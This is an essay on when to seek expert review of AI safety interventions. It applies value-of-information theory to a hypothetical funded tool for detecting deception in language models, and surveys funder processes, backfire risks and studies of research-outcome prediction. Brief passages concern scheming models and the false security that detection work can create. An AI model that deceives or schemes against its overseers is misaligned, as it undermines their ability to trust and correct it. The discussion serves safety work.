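# Value of information and the costs of vetting AI safety interventions before acting

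## The choice between acting now and asking first

Vetting means asking people with relevant knowledge to judge a plan before anyone carries it out. In AI safety, an intervention is any action meant to reduce risks from artificial intelligence, such as a grant, a law, a research programme, a disclosure or a public campaign. How much vetting an intervention should get is partly a question in decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, and partly a practical question about whom to ask and how long they take. Review can catch errors, but it takes weeks or months, and some plans are no longer workable after that delay.

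In a hypothetical case, a small fund receives a proposal from a researcher who wants to build and publish a tool for detecting deception in language models. If the tool works, developers will catch dishonest models before release. If it works only in demonstrations, developers may trust it anyway, stop looking for deception, and release a model they would otherwise have held back. The fund's programme officer thinks the good outcome is more likely but is not sure. She can fund the proposal today, show it to people who know more than she does, or turn it down.

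Funders get proposals of this kind. The Long-Term Future Fund's *The grant decision boundary* lists disguised applications that the fund narrowly accepted or rejected, including one for a six-month stipend to do independent research on detecting deception.

### What asking can look like

Light vetting can mean that one person decides. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which distributes money mainly from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gives about forty people budgets of typically $400,000 each, and each person can approve a grant alone. Under the rules in *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*, approval can come as soon as a week after the request. A panel rates the grant later, and the approver's budget grows or shrinks with the rating. This gives approvers a reason to be careful, but the rating comes too late to stop a harmful plan.

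The next step up from reading a proposal is a conversation. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), a call for technical safety research from one of the field's largest funders, said that the written material and a short video call would probably be enough to decide on a small grant. Larger grants needed more discussion, and the funder aimed to decide within roughly two months of receiving the full proposal. Under the Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* on multi-agent security, staff read every submission and send the strong ones to outside technical advisers, with decisions due within eight weeks of a quarterly deadline. A researcher who misses the deadline by a day could therefore wait about five months for a decision.

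Some funders have several people judge an application before they approve it. *Our grantmaking process* describes how this works at the ARM Fund, which funds work against catastrophic AI risks. One investigator writes an assessment and scores the application from −5 to +5. Other fund managers then read both and add their own scores, and the fund approves the grant if the average passes a threshold, likely between 2.5 and 3.

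The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, ran something closer to a scientific funding panel. According to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the institute received more than 800 applications and shortlisted 101, expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and 60 projects were funded. The timetable in the institute's *The Alignment Project* (2025) allowed eight to ten weeks between the first deadline and the decision, including four for shortlisted applicants to improve their proposals with its help.

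The length of a review is only loosely related to how closely a proposal is examined. The Survival and Flourishing Fund needs six to eight months for its own panel round, yet it requires panel members only to skim each eligible application. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, a member of such a panel complained that members lack information professional grantmakers have and that most had never done the job before, though this is one person's account. A programme officer who wants to know what a review will tell her should ask who will read the proposal and what they already know.

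### How a safety plan can do harm

Investors in a failed start-up usually lose only what they put in. The ARM Fund contrasts this with its own grantmaking, where a bad grant can be worse than no grant. The harm is easy to overlook because it is always relative to what would have happened otherwise. *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the example of a first-year medical student who takes charge of an injured pedestrian. A passer-by who was about to call an ambulance leaves it to the student. Everyone sees the student helping, but the patient gets worse care than if the student had not stepped in.

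Safety research can make AI more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, came largely out of work on alignment and helped turn language models into products that hundreds of millions of people wanted to use. Maharaj (2025), in *Disaster Preparedness for AI Safety*, warns that alignment, robustness and scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems too capable for people to check directly) all "have the potential to just be capabilities increases", and that bad actors could use the results of evaluations or interpretability work to improve their own systems.

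*Quotes: Recent discussions of backfire risks in AI safety* includes a subtler version from the writer Wei Dai. Dai argues that company leaders are unlikely to release a model while it has problems they can see and understand, so solving those problems brings the release forward and leaves less time for obscure problems that executives aren't worried about. If Dai is right, a project can do exactly what its proposal promised and still have low or negative value, and an expert who checks only whether the method works would miss this.

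The deception tool poses a different danger, misplaced confidence. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, described almost this case in an October 2025 interview excerpted in *Quotes*. He said work on catching a scheming model may go fine and still give people "a false sense of security", so that they move on to other things. Or it may fail after drawing people away from another approach that would have succeeded. The ARM Fund worries about "safety-washing", a term modeled on greenwashing for work that makes dangerous AI look safe and leads to complacency.

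*AI Safety: A Climb To Armageddon?* takes this line of thought to its extreme. It argues that if AI will eventually fail, more powerful systems do more damage when they fail, and safety measures let systems grow more powerful before failing, then safety work does more harm than good on average. The argument depends most on the first premise. Someone who thinks safety work can prevent the failure rather than just delay it can reject the conclusion. The paper considers an optimistic reply of this kind and two others, and argues that all three face obstacles.

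Laws can also backfire. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* presents a formal model of a regulator who sets a minimum safety standard, a company that builds a general-purpose system, and specialists who adapt the system for particular uses and share the revenue. In this model, weak rules that fall mainly on the specialists can lower overall safety. Real markets are more complicated, but the result is awkward for anyone drafting a bill, because regulating only the uses and not the underlying technology sounds like the moderate option.

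An action can also harm the reputation of AI safety. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, said he was earning money in order to give it away, in line with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. FTX collapsed in 2022 and prosecutors charged him with fraud. According to 80,000 Hours, the damage spread to every area he had claimed to want to help, which included AI safety. More recently, *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) describes a wave of attacks on people who warn about AI, following a viral resignation. The attackers' claim that AI safety is a bought-and-paid-for influence campaign has gained ground with several politicians and the White House. Johnston, who writes for an advocacy outlet, traces much of this to industry insiders and political groups. These opponents might have found another occasion to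 attack, so the episode is poor evidence that the resignation was a mistake.

Political goodwill can run out without any scandal. 80,000 Hours imagines a fundraiser who takes a half-formed idea to every millionaire who might be interested. The donors say no and become less likely to meet the next person with a similar idea. Legislators plausibly react the same way, so a clumsy bill may make them less willing to consider a better one. Karnofsky thinks AI is worse than global health in this respect because, whatever someone is attempting, "there's some coalition that's trying to do the exact opposite".

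Some plans lower one risk by raising another. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, discussed an example in November 2025. Having only a handful of AI companies makes regulation and coordination easier, but it also leaves a very powerful technology in very few hands. Which danger matters more depends on how likely people are to lose control of AI. Toner's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, observed that similarly well-informed people put the chance of such a catastrophe anywhere from one in a thousand to one in two. A reviewer's verdict on such a plan may therefore depend more on the reviewer's own estimate of that chance than on the plan itself.

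The risk of accidental harm is not unique to AI, but it is high there. Dalton and Vollmer (2018) pointed out in a talk that global development has a large literature on what works, while in newer areas such as AI policy it is much easier to do more harm than good. 80,000 Hours suggests that AI policy and strategy may be the riskiest field it recommends.

Several funders therefore screen for harm as well as merit. The ARM Fund tries to weed out grants with a high enough probability of a large downside, and names faster AI progress and safety-washing as particular concerns. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Assessment Criteria* include whether a project might contribute to more dangerous systems and whether the applicants manage that risk properly. Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025) included a criterion called "Project risks" in its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance,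 which closed in January 2026. It wanted applicants to identify and rank the failures that mattered, without having to list every conceivable one or show that the project was free of risk. It left most of this to the full application, after a first screening on other criteria. This means that the first person to look for harms is the applicant, who is also the person most convinced that the plan is good.

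### Weighing the good outcome against the bad

Nearly every plan might do harm, so the standard approach is to compare plans by expected value instead of refusing all the risky ones. A plan's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

Give the deception tool some invented numbers. It has a 70% chance of helping, worth +100 points, and a 30% chance of doing harm, worth −150 points. Doing nothing counts as 0. The points stand for whatever the funder cares about, and only their relative sizes matter. The expected value of funding the tool at once is

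0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (−150) = 70 − 45 = +25.

The 25 points are an average. If the fund backed a hundred such tools, about seventy would gain a total of 7,000 points and about thirty would lose a total of 4,500, leaving 2,500, or 25 per tool. Since 25 is more than 0, acting now beats dropping the plan, even though the loss from a harmful tool is larger than the gain from a helpful one. With these stakes, funding stops being worthwhile once the chance of harm passes 40%.

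A funder would get the 30% mostly from judgement, and often nobody writes it down. The Long-Term Future Fund (2023) guessed that its managers made explicit back-of-the-envelope calculations for 5–20% of its grants. *Quotes* raises a deeper objection, expressing doubt that anyone can weigh the backfire effects against the benefits precisely enough to call an intervention good or bad on balance without being arbitrary. For the deception tool, moving the chance of harm from 20% to 45% moves the expected value from +50 to −12.5, and a sensible person could defend either figure. But this doubt applies to rejecting the plan as much as to funding it. An officer who accepts these stakes and turns the tool down because it might do harm is acting as if the chance of harm were above 40%, even if she has never estimated it.

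She might reasonably want to ask someone before relying on her 30% estimate. If a reviewer correctly identifies the tool as harmful, she can stop and get 0 instead of −150. The value of asking depends on how often reviewers are right.

### Two ways for a review to be wrong

Review can make two kinds of error: clearing a harmful plan, which is a miss, or flagging a good one, which is a false alarm. In the example, a miss loses 150 points, and a false alarm, if the officer acts on it, loses the 100 points that the tool would have gained.

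Reviewers can cut down on misses by being stricter, and the price is more false alarms. Suppose a fund receives a hundred proposals like the deception tool, seventy good and thirty harmful, and scores them much as the ARM Fund does. Good proposals tend to score higher, but the scores overlap, since some good ideas look alarming and some bad ones look sound. With a low bar, the fund stops 15 of the harmful proposals and 5 of the good ones. It then raises the bar and stops 27 of the harmful ones, along with 25 of the good. Misses have fallen from 15 to 3, and false alarms have risen from 5 to 25. The higher bar saves 12 × 150 = 1,800 points and gives up 20 × 100 = 2,000, so here the stricter fund does slightly worse, although each miss hurts more than each false alarm. Slightly different counts would reverse that. (A real fund's bar also rations money, so a rejection need not be a warning of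 harm.)

Funded tools that fail probably get more than their share of attention, because the failure is visible and has a funder's name on it, while nobody sees what a rejected tool would have done. 80,000 Hours worries that its warnings will most influence cautious people, who need them least. Dalton and Vollmer argue that too few projects go ahead when every member of a group must agree before anyone acts.

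Moving the bar only trades one error for the other. To reduce both, a fund needs scores that distinguish good plans from harmful ones more reliably, which usually requires better-informed reviewers or more time with the proposal. The most obvious drawback is delay, since a tool that arrives six months late protects nobody during those six months. Vetting also uses reviewers' time, which is scarce enough that Coefficient Giving counts the hours a project will take from evaluators as part of its cost. Each extra reader of a sensitive plan makes a leak more likely, including the outside advisers to whom funders may send an application. Finally, the opportunity can disappear before the review is finished, making even a correct verdict useless.

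## What a review is worth

To decide whether a review is worth these costs, the programme officer needs to know how much she might gain from it. Decision theorists call this gain the value of information, which is how much better she can expect to do if she learns something before choosing than if she chooses now.

Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer worked out how to value a sample of data in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). In 1966 Ronald Howard applied similar reasoning to a construction company that is bidding for a contract and does not know its rivals' lowest bid. He calculated the most the company should pay a clairvoyant to reveal that bid, which is an upper limit on what any real forecast of it is worth. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) traces the underlying idea back to an unpublished note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by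 the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

### Perfect and imperfect information

The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the gain from learning the truth for certain before deciding. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, gives the standard definition, which in slightly simpler notation is

EVPI = E[maxₐ V(a, s)] − maxₐ E[V(a, s)].

Here a is an action, such as funding the deception tool or turning it down, and s is the true state of the world, in this case whether the tool would help or do harm. V(a, s) is the value of taking action a in state s. E is the expected value over the states, and maxₐ is the value of the best available action. The right-hand term is the expected value of the best single action the officer can choose without knowing the state. In the left-hand term, she learns the state first and picks the best action for it, and the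 resulting values are averaged over the states.

If she knew the truth about the tool, she would fund it in the 70% of cases where it helps and turn it down in the rest. That is worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70 points. Funding it at once is worth 25, so the EVPI is 70 − 25 = 45. This equals the 30% chance of harm times the 150 points she would avoid losing. If the delay and fees of a review would lose her 50 points, she can rule it out without estimating how good the reviewer is.

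Real reviewers make mistakes. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the gain from an imperfect signal:

EVSI = E_y[maxₐ E[V(a, s) | y]] − maxₐ E[V(a, s)].

The new symbol y is the signal, here the reviewer's verdict. E[V(a, s) | y] is the average value of action a once the officer has heard the verdict and revised her probabilities, and E_y averages over the verdicts she might hear. (Statisticians had samples of data in mind, hence the name.)

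Suppose the reviewer is right 80% of the time, about good and harmful plans alike. Before she sends the proposal, the officer can expect four outcomes with these probabilities:

| | Reviewer clears it | Reviewer flags it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool would help | 56% | 14% |
| Tool would do harm | 6% | 24% |

The reviewer clears the tool 62% of the time. The chance of harm then falls from 30% to 6/62, or just under 10%, and funding is worth about 76 points. The other 38% of the time the reviewer flags it. The chance of harm rises to 24/38, or 63%, funding is worth about −58, and the officer does better to turn the tool down. Her expected value with the review is therefore

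0.56 × 100 − 0.06 × 150 = 56 − 9 = 47,

which is 22 more than she gets by funding the tool at once. The same 22 comes from adding up what the flags do. They save 0.24 × 150 = 36 points by stopping harmful tools and lose 0.14 × 100 = 14 by stopping good ones. So a reviewer who is right four times out of five delivers a little under half of what perfect information would.

### A verdict that changes nothing

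Now suppose the reviewer is right only 60% of the time. The review is then worth nothing, even though the reviewer is still more accurate than a coin toss.

Of all the cases this reviewer sees, 28% are good tools wrongly flagged and 18% are harmful tools rightly flagged. A flag therefore raises the chance of harm from 30% to 18/46, or 39%. Funding is worthwhile up to a 40% chance of harm, so the officer should fund a flagged tool as well as a cleared one. She would have funded the tool without the review, so her expected value stays at 25.

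Let q be the reviewer's accuracy. Funding flagged tools adds 0.7 × (1 − q) × 100 − 0.3 × q × 150, or 70 − 115q, to the officer's expected value. She should reject flagged tools only if this is negative, which requires q to be above 70/115, or about 61%. The review is worth 0 up to that accuracy and 115q − 70 above it, so each further percentage point of accuracy adds 1.15 points of value.

"Right 80% of the time" can mislead unless it holds for good and harmful plans separately. A reviewer who cleared every proposal like this one would be right 70% of the time, but the officer would learn nothing from asking. When accuracy differs between good and harmful plans, following the reviewer's flags is worth 45 times the share of harmful plans caught, minus 70 times the share of good plans flagged by mistake. For the fund that scored a hundred proposals, this is 17.5 points per proposal with the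 low bar and 15.5 with the high one, so either bar is better than funding everything.

A review has value only if some answer would change what the officer does. *Don't Look Now*, by Ahmed and Salow, gives a similar example in which someone can bet a dollar at even odds on a horse called Red Rum, and a tipster offers her a free forecast. The forecast improves her prospects only if she would think a win more likely than not after one forecast and less likely than not after the other. If she is already confident enough, a forecast from a tipster with a decent record may not change her decision.

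The officer can apply the test before sending the proposal to anyone, by writing down what a reviewer would have to tell her to make her stop. If she can't think of anything plausible, perhaps because she has already promised the money, she should skip the review or admit that it serves another purpose, such as sharing the blame.

One such purpose is improving the plan. A reviewer may point out that the tool would be much safer if the researcher published its failure rates alongside it. This gives the officer a third option, which may be better than funding the original or rejecting it. The ceiling of 45 points applies only to the choice between those two, so a review that suggests a good enough fix can be worth more.

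### Why free advice should not hurt

The weak reviewer was worth nothing but did no harm. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that, under certain assumptions, free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision. According to Torsell, Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer to act on the probability that rests on more evidence, when two probabilities can each be correct relative to the evidence behind them.

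The proof is short, and the deception tool shows how it works. With a review, the officer has four possible policies:

| Policy | Expected value, reviewer 80% right | Expected value, reviewer 60% right |
|---|---|---|
| Fund the tool whatever the verdict | 25 | 25 |
| Turn it down whatever the verdict | 0 | 0 |
| Fund it only if the reviewer clears it | 47 | 24 |
| Fund it only if the reviewer flags it | −22 | 1 |

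She can already fund the tool or turn it down. A review gives her two more options, and adding options to a list cannot make the best one worse. The statistician Leonard Savage, whose decision theory Good used, had made the same point in the 1950s. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* quotes his remark that "the person is free to ignore the observation".

In symbols, let g(y, a) be the value of action a in the cases where the verdict is y, multiplied by the probability of those cases. Good's proof rests on the inequality

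Σ_y maxₐ g(y, a) ≥ maxₐ Σ_y g(y, a),

where Σ_y means adding up over the verdicts. On the left the officer picks the best action for each verdict, and on the right she picks one action for all of them. With the better reviewer, funding contributes 47 after a clearance and −22 after a flag. The left side is 47 + 0 = 47, and the right side is 47 − 22 = 25. The two sides are equal only when a single action is best after every verdict, as with the weaker reviewer.

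The theorem is about expected value, so a review can still leave an officer worse off than if she had not asked for it. If she listens to the better reviewer, she has a 14% chance of turning down a tool that would have helped.

Philosophers have since spelled out what the proof takes for granted. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, and Ahmed and Salow between them bring out these premises:

- The decision maker ranks actions by their expected value, with a single probability for each possibility.
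- The evidence costs her nothing, whether in money, time or missed opportunities.
- Gathering the evidence does not change whether the plan would work.
- She learns exactly one of several possible results, and no two of them could both be true.
- She will revise her probabilities correctly and then choose the best action, and she knows this in advance.

Each of these can fail. Ahmed and Salow concentrate on cases that a funder will rarely meet. In one, someone glances at a clock with a single hand that can point to any of sixty positions. She can tell where it points only to within one position either way. Before looking, she can buy a bet that the position is odd or a bet that it is even. Each costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins. If the hand points to 53, she learns from the glance only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so she bets on even and loses. The same thing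 happens wherever the hand points, so she would do better not to look. The result depends on a disputed account of what someone learns from a glance, and it requires that she can't work out exactly what she has learned. A written verdict of "don't fund this" does not raise that problem.

Their other case involves attitudes to risk. A lottery draws a number from 1 to 100. Most people would take a certain $1 million over a gamble that pays $5 million on the numbers 2 to 11, $1 million on 12 to 100 and nothing on 1. But most would also take $5 million on 2 to 11 over $1 million on 1 to 11, when both pay nothing otherwise. Now suppose they can learn, before choosing, whether the number is above 11. If it is, the options within each pair pay the same. If it isn't, the two pairs become the same choice, so anyone who chooses consistently must be willing to go against an original preference in at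 least one pair. Such a person has a reason to refuse the information. These preferences violate expected value theory, and Ahmed and Salow leave open the old dispute over whether they are irrational or merely cautious. A funder who averages over many grants has less reason to have such preferences than someone making a single decision about a fortune.

### When advice has a price, or changes the situation

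Good limited the theorem to evidence whose cost is small enough to ignore. When it isn't, the officer subtracts the cost from the EVSI. A review that is right 80% of the time and costs 20 points leaves her with a gain of 2. One that is right 60% of the time has an EVSI of zero, so she loses whatever it costs. Thinking can also cost more than it is worth. Savage noticed that his theory, taken strictly, would require someone betting on a remote digit of π to calculate it first, even if the calculation cost more than the prize.

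Delay is often the biggest drawback of a review, and it can outweigh the value of the extra evidence. In *Value of Information in Dynamic Decision Making*, Shaiderman and Solan (2026) consider a navy searching for a submarine that moves every day. Each day the searchers check one sector and learn whether the submarine is there, and on a fixed final day they must name its location. A later final day gives them more observations, but it also gives the submarine more time to move. The later date never hurts if the submarine's chance of being in each sector is the same every day, but it can hurt if those chances are still changing. In one of the paper's examples, the searchers' prospects get worse with every added day. An officer reviewing a tool for detecting deception in today's models may face the same problem if developers replace those models before the review is finished.

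Sometimes checking does the damage. Skyrms borrows an example from an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment. He lights it beforehand to check that it's dry, so it's already used up when he needs it.

Other people's reactions can have the same effect. Wheeler describes a game, due to the economist Martin Osborne, in which a player has one safe move and two risky ones. Which risky move wins depends on a fact that neither she nor her partner knows. Without that knowledge, she plays safe, the partner cooperates, and each gets 2. Now suppose she learns the fact and the partner knows she has. The partner expects her to choose the winning risky move, which would leave a cooperating partner with nothing, so the partner stops cooperating and she gets at most 1.5.

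Something similar could happen to an advocacy group negotiating voluntary safety commitments with an AI company. The company may be willing to sign while neither side knows which clauses will constrain it most. If it learns that the group has paid an expert to find out, it may walk away. This loss comes from the company knowing that the group sought advice, so the group can avoid it by keeping the consultation private.

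Suppose news of the deception tool's review lets opponents prepare, so that a working tool gains only 60 points instead of 100. With the better reviewer, the officer's expected value is 0.56 × 60 − 0.06 × 150 = 24.6, slightly less than the 25 from funding the tool quietly.

### Misusing a verdict

The table of policies shows that a free review can do harm even without any rivals. An officer who always obeys the weaker reviewer funds the tool only if it is cleared, and gets 24 points instead of 25. The loss is small because the reviewer's 60% accuracy is close to the threshold. If she believes a reviewer is right 80% of the time but the true rate is 55%, she gets about 18 points by obeying, 7 fewer than if she had never asked for a review.

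Ahmed and Salow cite the economist John Geanakoplos, who showed that the theorem can fail for people who take signals at face value, forget things, think wishfully or cling to their opinions. Wishful thinking is probably the most common of these in grantmaking. An officer who is keen on a project may accept a favourable review and find reasons to dismiss an unfavourable one. If she would fund the tool either way, she gives up the 22 points a good reviewer could have gained her and still pays for the review.

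Institutions can create the same problem by taking away the option to ignore advice. Iskandar proves that free information cannot have negative value, even for a very cautious decision maker, as long as she may act as if she had never received it, and gives an example in which it has negative value when she must respond to it. A fund must respond to a review if it gives the reviewer a binding veto. In practice, it must also respond if it could never defend overruling a written objection to a project that later went wrong. A veto makes sense only for reviewers whose accuracy is well above the threshold.

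### Ranges instead of single probabilities

All these calculations start from a 30% chance of harm, but the officer may feel that her evidence supports only a range, say 20% to 45%. Iskandar represents this range with a credal set, a set of probability distributions all compatible with the evidence.

An analyst can use the range by calculating the ordinary EVPI at every point in it. For the deception tool, the EVPI is 30 points if the chance of harm is 20%, rises to 60 at 40%, and falls to 55 at 45%, so the highest value lies inside the range. Iskandar proves that the lowest EVPI always occurs at an extreme of the credal set but that the highest need not, so an analyst who checks only the most optimistic and most pessimistic assumptions may underestimate what information could be worth.

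The officer might instead adopt a cautious rule for acting on ranges, such as Γ-maximin (gamma-maximin), which means choosing the action whose worst expected value is highest. Funding the tool at once is worth −12.5 at worst, so she turns it down and gets 0. If she asks the reviewer who is right 80% of the time and funds the tool only if it is cleared, her expected value is at least 30.5, even if the chance of harm is 45%. Her caution makes the review more valuable in this case, since it is worth 30.5 points to her, compared with 22 for the officer who settled on 30%.

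It can also make free advice look harmful. Wheeler gives an example that goes back to the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld. Someone thinks Germany's chance of winning the next World Cup is anywhere from 10% to 90%. She can bet one euro, at even odds, that a fair coin will "match" the result, landing heads if Germany wins or tails if Germany loses. Whatever Germany's chances, the coin matches with probability one half, so the bet has an expected value of 0. Her only alternative is to pay 50 cents for certain, so she prefers the bet.

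Then she sees the coin land heads. The bet is now a bet on Germany, with a probability of success anywhere from 10% to 90% and a worst expected value of −80 cents, so she pays the 50 cents to avoid it. She would have done the same after tails. Since she can foresee all this, she would rather not see the coin, even though looking is free.

A Bayesian can reasonably take this as an argument against the cautious rule. But someone who keeps the rule has this problem only if she reconsiders after the toss. Iskandar applies the rule to whole policies, chosen in advance. One such policy is to take the bet however the coin lands. Its expected value is guaranteed to be 0, so seeing the coin does her no harm. The exception therefore depends on whether she can stick to a plan. A fund can get some of this protection by writing down, before it sends a proposal out for review, what it will do after each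 possible verdict.

### If the inputs are guesses

The officer needs to know whether the review is worth doing, not its exact value. Nobody knows the chance of harm, the size of the harm or the reviewer's accuracy, so multiplying three guesses together and reporting that the review is worth exactly 22 points would be false precision. But she can check how far her guesses would have to move before the answer changed.

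In this table, the chance of harm varies and the stakes stay the same. The last column gives the accuracy a reviewer must exceed, on both good and harmful plans, for the review to be worth anything.

| Chance of harm | Funding at once | Perfect information | Reviewer 80% right | Reviewer 60% right | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 86% |
| 20% | 50 | 30 | 8 | 0 | 73% |
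| 30% | 25 | 45 | 22 | 0 | 61% |
| 40% | 0 | 60 | 36 | 12 | 50% |
| 50% | −25 | 50 | 25 | 0 | 60% |
| 60% | −50 | 40 | 14 | 0 | 69% |

Review is most valuable when the chance of harm is 40%, where the officer is indifferent between funding the tool and rejecting it. It becomes less valuable as the plan gets either safer or more dangerous. At 60%, she would reject the tool without a review, so a review helps only if it leads her to fund a good tool. Close calls therefore deserve more reviewers than the most alarming plans do. The weaker reviewer is useful only for close calls, when the chance of harm is between about 31% and 50%.

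If the officer is confident that the chance of harm is between 20% and 45%, the better review is worth between 8 and 36 points. She should get it if it costs 5 points and skip it if it costs 40, and she doesn't have to defend her guess of 30% in either case. If it costs 20, the answer depends on whether the chance of harm is above or below about 29%. Her guess is close to that threshold, so she would lose little by choosing wrongly.

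Iskandar runs the same kind of check on whether to adopt a treatment that reduces the side effects of chemotherapy. Perfect information is worth about £329 per patient under the central assumptions, and between £84 and £514 across all the assumptions that the evidence allows. If research must be worth at least £50 per patient to be justified, it would be justified under all of these assumptions, and if the threshold is £800, under none of them. At £250, the central estimate alone would clearly justify the research, but some of the other admissible assumptions would not.

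This only partly answers the sceptic, because the range is also a judgement. If the officer won't commit to a range narrower than 5% to 70%, the better review is worth between 0 and 36 points, and she can rule out only very expensive reviews.

The other inputs need the same treatment. If a harmful tool would lose 300 points instead of 150, funding without a review is worth −20 points, the officer would reject by default, and the better review is worth 38. The reviewer's accuracy also matters. With the original stakes, a reviewer who is right 65% of the time is worth less than 5 points, compared with 22 for one who is right 80% of the time. The officer can at least check the guess about accuracy against evidence, because researchers have measured how often experts correctly predict whether a plan will work.

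## How well experts predict whether a plan will work

The better reviewer's 80% accuracy was invented. For the deception tool, a review has no value unless the reviewer is right more than about 61% of the time, so it matters a lot whether real experts are closer to 80% or 60%. There seems to be no large set of AI safety plans with known outcomes on which to test experts. The nearest evidence comes from experiments in which experts predicted results that researchers could later check.

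### Choosing the better of two research ideas

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) asked 25 experts in natural language processing to compare pairs of ideas from published AI papers, such as two methods for jailbreaking a model (getting it to ignore its safety training). For each pair, the experts judged which idea had won on more of the benchmarks. Five experts were assigned to each of five topics, including alignment. They read descriptions that left out the results and spent about nine minutes on each pair.

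The majority of five experts picked the winner in 22 of 45 pairs, or 48.9%, which is no better than chance. Counting only the best expert on each topic raises the figure to 60.0%, but the team identified the best experts from their answers to these same pairs, and one of five people who are all guessing will usually do well by luck. A version of GPT-4.1 that the team had trained on 6,000 older pairs got 64.4%.

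These numbers are rough, because with only 45 pairs the majority's true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 35% to 63%. The pairs were also hard, since the trained model got 77% on the full set of 1,585. And a fund's investigator would presumably spend longer than nine minutes on an application. Still, these experts were judging work in their own specialities, and some of their mistakes were systematic. They often chose the more mathematical idea in pairs where it had done worse.

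Experts may predict poorly partly because they get little feedback. They learn how the ideas they tried turned out, but rarely how the ones they rejected would have done. A model can train on thousands of comparisons between ideas where the winner is known. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a small open model this way in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, and it picked the winner in 77.1% of new pairs. GPT-5, a far larger model without that training, picked the winner in 61.1%. So the descriptions of ideas contain clues about what will work, even if experts miss many of them.

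### How ratings change once someone does the work

A grant reviewer usually rates one proposal at a time, and a proposal can look better than the project it leads to. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, measured the difference. In an earlier study, reviewers had rated research ideas from human experts and from an AI system, and had preferred the AI's. For the follow-up, 43 researchers each carried out one of these ideas, which the team assigned at random. They spent an average of 103 hours on it and wrote a short paper. Then 58 reviewers rated the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. The average scores, out of 10, were:

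| | Before the project | After the project |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness, human ideas | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Effectiveness, AI ideas | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall, human ideas | 4.60 | 3.97 |
| Overall, AI ideas | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI's ideas led by more than a point on effectiveness before anyone had carried out the projects, but trailed by more than half a point afterwards. With so few projects, that final deficit could be chance, but the steeper fall in the AI ideas' scores is statistically significant. For individual ideas, the correlation between scores before and after was weak in most cases, and the AI ideas that reviewers had found most exciting tended to be less exciting once someone had tried them.

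The first reviewers mostly assumed that the method would work and asked how interesting it would be if it did. One called an outcome "pretty hard to predict" and would give a favourable verdict only if the experiments succeeded. The later reviewers could see whether the method had beaten the alternatives. They also complained about missing comparisons with earlier work, unsuitable metrics and heavy computing requirements. The first reviewers had almost entirely overlooked these problems, though some must have been visible in the proposals.

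Some ideas lost other strengths when researchers carried them out. Reviewers had liked one AI idea's plan to have native speakers rate the model's answers. The researcher who carried it out used a language model as the judge instead, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. Researchers made the same kind of substitution in six of the AI ideas, but excluding those six did not change the overall result.

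The later scores are still opinions, and nearly all the ideas were new ways of prompting language models. The people who carried out the ideas also hadn't come up with them, whereas grant applicants normally carry out their own. But the study is a reason for funders to be wary of attractive proposals, especially now that applicants can have a language model write them.

### Predicting how large an effect will be

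Language models now make this kind of prediction fairly well in a narrow setting. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested this using ordinary solutions to eight past machine-learning competitions. Three models proposed and implemented changes to these solutions, half meant to improve the score and half to worsen it. Five frontier models predicted the results, and the team compared the predictions with the outcomes for 269 changes.

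The best predictor, Claude Opus 5.5, accounted for 49% of the variance in outcomes (R² = 0.49) and got the direction right for 82% of the changes. The weakest, Kimi K3, had an R² of 0.13 and got the direction right for 69%. Since half the changes were intended to make things worse, the direction may have been easier to predict than it would be for grant applications, which are all meant to help.

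An R² of 0.49 is more useful for choosing among ideas than it sounds, because of a rule that Bansal and colleagues derive from a simple model. Suppose predictions and outcomes both follow a normal distribution, and let r be the correlation between them, which is the square root of R². Measure everything in standard deviations from the average. An idea with a predicted score of p then has an expected outcome of r × p. With ten ideas to choose from, the highest prediction will be about 1.54 on average, and so will the best actual outcome. Someone who picks the top-ranked idea can therefore expect r × 1.54, and someone who somehow knew the best idea would get 1.54. The ratio is r whatever the number of ideas:

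share of the best idea's gain = √R².

For Opus 5.5 this is √0.49 = 0.7, so the idea it ranks first brings about 70% of the gain that the best idea would have brought over an average one. Even for Kimi K3, the figure is 36%. A fund that must choose two projects from forty can therefore benefit from quite a weak ranker. The rule is less useful to an officer with a single proposal, because she needs to know whether the proposed tool is better than nothing, and a plan can rank first even when every plan on the list is harmful.

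All five models underestimated large effects. When a change moved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted about 1.2, a slope of 0.61. Someone using a forecast needs the reverse slope, which gives the expected outcome for a given prediction. It equals R² divided by the first slope, or 0.49 / 0.61 = 0.8. So when Opus 5.5 predicted a change of one standard deviation, the real change averaged about 0.8. By this measure, its predictions were slightly too large. The same calculation gives 0.6 to 0.7 for the other models.

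Accuracy also varied widely across tasks. GPT-6 Astra's R² was 0.81 on one competition and 0.02 on another, so a good record on one kind of project may be weak evidence of accuracy on another.

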